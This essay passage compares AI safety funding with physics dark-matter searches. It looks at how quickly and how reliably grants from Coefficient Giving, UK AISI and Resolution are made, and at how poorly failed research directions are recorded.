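AI safety can change course much faster than the search for WIMPs. American agencies took more than two years to choose LZ, which has occupied a large team ever since. Resolution had $160 million confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator who recommends it. Inside a company, a team leader can end a two-week project without asking any funder.

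Physics funding decisions are slow partly because they have to be, but the delay also gives more people a chance to object. A physics panel has to compare rival projects and publish its priorities, whereas two people at a foundation can approve a grant without any outsider seeing what they rejected. Their speed is an advantage only if they choose good grants or can quickly stop funding bad ones.

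Quick decisions also make support less reliable. When UK AISI announced its first 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. It would be very hard to build a xenon detector with such unpredictable funding, but a small research group can sometimes continue its work by changing employers.

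AI safety may become slower to change direction as its grants grow. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Organisations of that size have staff to keep and leases to pay, so they will find it harder to change subject than a group of five would, though still easier than the LZ team would.

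### Who keeps a record of failure?

Physicists keep much better records than AI safety researchers do, because each null search produces an exclusion limit that anyone can look up. Funders' reasons for continuing to support the searches are harder to trace.

Failed ideas in AI safety often go unpublished. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may withhold safety research to protect a commercial advantage or national security, or because nobody wants to write it up. The commenter who complained of genius worship said that most people "pivot quietly" and thanked Nanda for explaining his change of direction in public.

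Grant announcements reveal little about how results affect funding. Open Philanthropy's interpretability pages typically give the recipient, amount and subject in a few sentences, without setting a test that the research should pass. Resolution's announcement says the money will either speed up progress or produce evidence of why alignment is hard, so a negative result would still count as useful. But $52 million of the $160 million depends on hiring and computing needs, not on results.

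The field argues about its failures more openly than most, and online posts can spread a negative result within days. Arb's annual survey tries to track ideas that did not work out. But readers have to piece the history together from scattered posts, and much of it is lost. The July 2026 dataset, for example, records 14 closures and changes of direction, with a date and a source for each, but has no column for the reason.
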